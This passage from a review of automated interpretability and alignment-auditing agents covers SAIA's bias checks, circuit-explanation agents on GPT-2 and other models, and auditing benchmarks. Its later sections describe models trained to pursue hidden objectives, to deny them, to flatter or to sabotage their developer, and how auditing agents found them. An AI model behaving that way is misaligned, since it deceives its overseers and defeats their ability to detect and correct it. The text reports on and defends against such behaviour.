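| Either attribute enough (OR) | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five AND models and one of the five OR models, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. The difference on AND models is fairly convincing, but the single success on OR models could easily be chance.

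The scores that an agent would see help to explain why OR is harder. Suppose that the object detector gives every bench 0.8 and that α is 0.9:

| Picture | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden bench in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An agent that starts from a wooden bench on a beach can discover the AND rule by changing the material and the setting one at a time, because either change makes the score drop sharply. Under the OR rule, neither change alone has any effect, so the agent may decide that both attributes are irrelevant. The score falls only if the agent changes both together.

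The self-check is also less likely to catch an incomplete answer for an OR model than for an AND model. Suppose SAIA concludes that the detector relies on wooden benches, and one picture in each group of ten shows a beach. For the AND model, the detector's scores average about 0.15 on the pictures with wooden benches and 0.08 on the others, so the conclusion fails the check and SAIA looks for what is missing. For the OR model, the averages are 0.80 and about 0.15, so the conclusion appears excellent even though it leaves out half of the rule.

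SAIA's developers suggest that it does badly on OR models because it stops once it has found one attribute. This can explain only one of the four failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. The developers also observe that SAIA had trouble isolating the attributes and sometimes named things that accompany them. For the OR bench detector, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often made of wood.

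### Attributes that nobody varied

The best argument for SAIA's check is that it produces new evidence. A language model that only rereads its own reasoning may find it just as convincing the second time. SAIA's check tests a prediction about 20 new pictures against scores from the model under study, so the scores can contradict the agent's explanation even when the agent is confident. Because the software runs the check and reports the results, SAIA also cannot invent them.

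But a language model still writes the prompts that determine which pictures are made, and an image generator fills in whatever the prompts leave open. The paper's main text identifies the language model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also SAIA's backbone, while the appendix lists GPT-4o. Either model is likely to vary many of the same things SAIA would.

SAIA might conclude that the apron detector relies on kitchens when it actually relies on women. The check would then compare aprons in kitchens with aprons in other places, such as workshops. If the prompts do not mention gender, the generator might draw women in eight of the ten kitchens and two of the ten workshops. With O(x) at 0.8 and α at 0.9, the kitchen images would average 0.66 and the workshop images 0.22. That gap could be large enough for the wrong conclusion to pass the check. Images of men in kitchens and women in workshops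 would expose the mistake, but someone would have to think to request them.

SAIA's developers noticed that their image generator almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". To test the effect, they used a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with either "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of "a man" from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the detector's reliance on men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the pictures showed mostly men, because the scores then gave little evidence that gender mattered.

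In a second test, half of SAIA's image prompts were blanked, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and either changed its approach or ignored the bad pictures. This is a useful safeguard against broken tools, but unrelated pictures are much easier to detect than plausible ones that are biased, such as a set in which all the people are men.

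The results on the counterfactual models fit this pattern. SAIA's explanations were less predictive for detectors with reversed associations, such as an apron detector that relies on men, than for detectors with the usual ones. They still improved with further rounds at both strengths of reliance. The developers think that the backbone's biases limit which hypotheses it generates, and the generator's biases probably make the unusual cases rarer in SAIA's experiments.

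They also measured how much SAIA's hypotheses vary, using CLIP to compare their wording. The average similarity between hypotheses about the same model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of all 130 models. SAIA's hypotheses therefore cover a wide range, but they can still omit the correct attribute.

### CLIP and YOLOv8 on real photographs

The developers also used SAIA on two models whose faults nobody had built in. One was CLIP, which they used as a recognizer by measuring how closely it matched a picture to a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". The other was YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers best from behind or at a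 45-degree angle.

There is no correct description to compare these findings with. The developers instead collected real photographs with and without each claimed attribute, which removes the image generator from the test. These are the average scores, with the attribute first and without it second:

| Concept | Model | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
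| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the expected direction on real photographs, and the developers treat this as strong support for SAIA's explanations. The evidence is stronger for YOLOv8 than for CLIP, because both YOLOv8 differences were larger on real photographs than on generated pictures, while all three CLIP differences were smaller. The difference for wine glasses is only 0.01, which is hard to tell from chance without a measure of how much the scores vary.

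A model's reliance on context is not always a fault. Little about a person's appearance shows that they are a teacher, so a classroom is a sensible clue. It would be much more serious if a car's detector missed people away from crosswalks. The developers leave users of the model to judge whether a particular reliance is a problem.

Real photographs differ from each other in many ways at once, which is the problem that experiments were meant to solve. People on a crosswalk are often in full view and walking side-on to the camera, while people elsewhere may be smaller or half hidden by parked cars. SAIA's description of what YOLOv8 responds to combines side-view walking poses with urban crossings. SAIA's editing tool should be able to replace the crosswalk with plain asphalt in the same photographs, which would show how much the crosswalk itself contributes.

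## What happened when the method was applied to the insides of language models?

MAIA and SAIA could change what went into a network and read what came out, but they could not change anything inside it. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues let an agent make changes inside language models and compared its explanations with those of human experts. Three of the eight researchers had also worked on FIND and MAIA. The agent's explanations came close to the experts', but they were no better than those the same language model wrote in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

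### Circuits and the tools for studying them

A circuit is the set of model components that together carry out one task. Most of the components in this study were attention heads, which copy information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A few were MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process information at a single position.

The best-known circuit lets the small model GPT-2 finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers had traced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 heads. Haklay and colleagues used 18 of these, which fall into six groups by function. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

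The agent had three main tools for finding out what a component does:

- Attention patterns show how much weight a head gives to each earlier word. If a head at the end of the sentence puts most of its weight on "Mary", it may be copying that name.
- The logit lens translates a component's output into words. It takes numbers from the middle of the network and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's numbers into a prediction. For an output h, the result is softmax(W · LN(h)), where LN rescales h, W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
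- Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced for a different text, and measures how the prediction changes.

Patching tests causes by changing values inside a model, much as MAIA tested them by editing input pictures. Suppose the agent takes a name mover's output from a sentence about Anna and John and inserts it into the sentence about Mary and John. If "Anna" becomes more likely, the head was carrying the name itself. If "Mary" becomes more likely instead, the head may carry only the position of the right name. The other two tools show what accompanies a prediction but not what causes it, so the researchers required patching in the agent's prompt.

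### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-Than: complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms: give the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
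| Coloured Objects: name the colour of an object described earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity Tracking: say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent was given the list of circuit components, so it did not have to find the circuits itself, and it explained the components one at a time. For each one, it started with 20 example prompts, along with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of them. In each round, the agent's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, interpreted the latest results, listed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component, and made 6,382 tool calls in total.

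Many of the agent's experiments used new prompts. To test whether an IOI head works only in sentences about giving, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To test whether the head needs people's names, it wrote about a company sending a proposal to a client. Once the agent had described every component, Claude grouped the components based on the descriptions, without further experiments.

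The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge to match each of the agent's explanations to the closest of the experts' descriptions of the groups in that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if the experts had put the component in the chosen group. Like FIND's unit tests, this is a multiple-choice test, so a vague explanation can pass if the options are different enough. Greater-Than has only two options, so random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also measured how well the agent's groups matched the experts' groups, which did not require a judge.

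The one-shot system used the same Claude model. The researchers ran all three tools on ten prompts, with ten randomly chosen alternatives for patching, and gave Claude the results to interpret in a single pass. This is a stronger baseline than the exemplar-based descriptions that MAIA had competed against, because it includes causal interventions. The comparison therefore tests whether an agent does better by choosing its own experiments than by interpreting the results of reasonable ones already run for it.

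The agent and the one-shot system performed about equally well on these six circuits. Neither consistently matched the experts, though Haklay and colleagues call both systems' results competitive.

### Doubtful labels and a remembered circuit

Haklay and colleagues do not conclude that choosing experiments is useless, partly because some of the expert labels are doubtful. For example, the label for the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit fitted only 42% of ordinary passages. The label could still be right for IOI sentences, which the experts had studied, but the agent's experiments had not consistently found the pattern either. In the Entity Tracking circuit, both systems found heads that did not always behave like the "value fetchers" the experts had described.

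The score also doesn't reflect how a system reached its conclusion, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as an explanation that survived ten attempts to refute it. The agent could test its ideas on new kinds of sentence, and did, while the one-shot system could not. The researchers consider this an advantage that their evaluation doesn't measure.

The most serious problem is that a model may have memorized the answer. Claude listed the heads in the IOI circuit by layer and number when it was asked about the circuit without being shown any experiments. In the published excerpt, its lists match the experts' exactly for four of the groups and include two extra heads for a fifth. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. An agent can therefore score well on such a task without learning anything from its experiments. FIND's randomly generated functions avoid this problem because no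 publication describes them.

The memorization was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the experts' terms either, although one described a head's "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published circuit perfectly, even though Claude had memorized it. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for circuits it did not claim to know, and its guess for Entity Tracking resembled the published explanation.

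To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments in the IOI task, the researchers corrupted the results before it saw them. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · true result + α · shuffled result.

Claude saw the true results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. The experiment covered seven values of α, with three runs at each. Accuracy for both the agent and the one-shot system changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher values.

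The fall shows that Claude was not simply reciting the circuit from memory, because its memory was just as good when the results were pure noise. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have either filled in the missing evidence from memory or found the true pattern in the noisy results. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right name. With α at 0.7, the name keeps about 27%, and in any one sentence some other word may get more than 60%. But if the researchers shuffle each sentence's results separately, the wrong word changes from sentence to sentence while the right name keeps recurring, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

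Claude may also combine memory and experiment, recalling a hypothesis and using the experiments only to confirm it. Clean results would then support the remembered answer, and noise would undermine it. Repeating the test on a circuit Claude could not have read about would help separate these explanations.

Khan and colleagues left the IOI tasks out of their benchmark of small transformers to reduce the risk of memorization. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

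The researchers also ran HyVE without its observation stage and without its validation stage. These are the shares of circuits for which it correctly described the overall task:

| Backbone | Full agent | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

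Testing hypotheses raised the score by 10 points for Claude and 14 for Gemini, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4, whose test plans were the soundest of the four. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its plans produced no evidence. These gains are compatible with the tie that Haklay and colleagues found, because HyVE without validation has no causal interventions, whereas their one-shot system had a fixed set. The two studies suggest that interventions help, but don't show how much an agent gains by choosing them itself.

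Khan and colleagues' results also confirm that a score doesn't always show how an agent reached its answer. They gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, using the same backbone as HyVE but no prescribed procedure. It described the overall task as accurately as HyVE did, at 77%, although it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs. HyVE was better at identifying the roles of individual components.

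### Swapping heads to test a grouping

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. A head's weights have two parts. One, called KQ, determines which words the head attends to, and the other, called OV, determines what information it copies from them. The researchers swap each part separately between two heads, run the model on 40 examples of the task, and compare its predictions for the next word before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

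d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions move after each swap. It is zero if they do not change.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

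(b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. The experts had put all the attention heads in the Greater-Than circuit into one group, which leaves nothing to compare, so the results cover the other five circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
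| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every circuit, and neither beat the other overall. The agent was ahead on the two IOI circuits and slightly behind on the other three, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The experts' groups scored highest or tied for highest on every circuit. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts' groups, which is some evidence that the silhouette score detects real structure.

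Even the experts' scores are far below 1. This may be because the experts grouped heads too loosely, as the doubtful labels suggest, or because swapping weights is a crude test. For example, two heads in different layers could do the same job but receive their information in different forms, so neither would work in the other's place.

The measure also evaluates only the groups, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but misdescribed what every group does would still get full marks. A model that remembers the experts' groups can also score well by reproducing them. The best one-shot run on IOI in GPT-2 scored 0.21, the same as the experts, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the run relied on evidence or memory. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

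### Auditing whole models

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system, such as flattering users or pursuing a secret goal. In 2025, Anthropic practised it in a game with human players. One team trained a model with a hidden objective. Four other teams, who didn't know what was wrong with the model, investigated it and some of its training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave it to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Like MAIA, it tended to settle on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts, since even five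 independent runs would include at least one success about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

The design is the one that FIND and SAIA's test bed had used. Researchers plant a property, an agent with tools investigates, and a score shows whether the agent found it. Knowing the answer also lets researchers add or remove a tool and measure the effect, as MAIA's developers did with exemplars and generated pictures. (Auditing researchers usually trace the design to the games for human teams.)

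An auditing agent studies the behaviour of a whole language model, which is quite different from studying a vision neuron. A neuron returns one number for each picture, so an agent can at least tell whether a test picture had an effect. A language model answers in free text, and its fault may appear only in a particular kind of conversation. Unlike a neuron, the model may also hide what the agent is looking for, because researchers can train it to deny its hidden behaviour.

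In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models of this kind from Meta's Llama 3.3. They chose 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained models to have each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, and then trained each model in one of two ways not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct.

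With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers then added other tools one at a time. The most useful ones left the model's internals alone and changed how the agent could prompt it:

| Added tool | Agent writes the prompts | Another model writes many varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model continue raw text, outside any chat | about 35% | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
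| Choose the first words of the model's reply | about 35% | 51.6% |

Agents often fail to use the right tool well, even when they have it. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. The FIND agents' search was similarly narrow. A varied set of prompts from another model helped these agents, much as ready-made words had helped the FIND agents.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely found this behaviour, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When another model's prompts made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target wrote messages from fictional Anthropic users. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with the weaker training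 against confession.

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier test than *AuditBench*.

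### Has access to internals helped?

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude from a single study that current tools for reading a model's internals do not clearly improve the work of interpretability agents. They call this an open challenge.

In that study, *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), an agent first investigated odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. MAIA runs the same kind of experiment by editing pictures instead of prompts. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

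Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading the model's activations would let a second agent predict such results. The second agent saw the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It could use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in words, or a model trained to answer questions about activations (an "activation oracle"). The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from the conversation alone. This held for two studied models and for agents built on models from three companies. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

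The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the model that describes activations in words stated the cause outright in only 0.6% of cases. An agent reading activations therefore has much the same problem as a person who looks at exemplars of dogs on grass and can't tell which of the two the neuron responds to.

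Earlier results had been more encouraging. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning its auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with access to a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The logit lens helped little on any kind of model, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

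Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers plant behaviours. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusual content in its activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. A mistake like the one about "max" and "min" doesn't leave unusual content, because its cause is already in the prompt. If they are right, success on planted behaviours overstates how much these tools would help with natural ones.

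The study's agents could read activations but not change them, because patching activations or editing the prompt would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore does not test the interventions that helped HyVE. It also covers only behaviour that editing the prompt can explain, whereas auditors would most like to use internals for questions that prompt edits cannot settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested.
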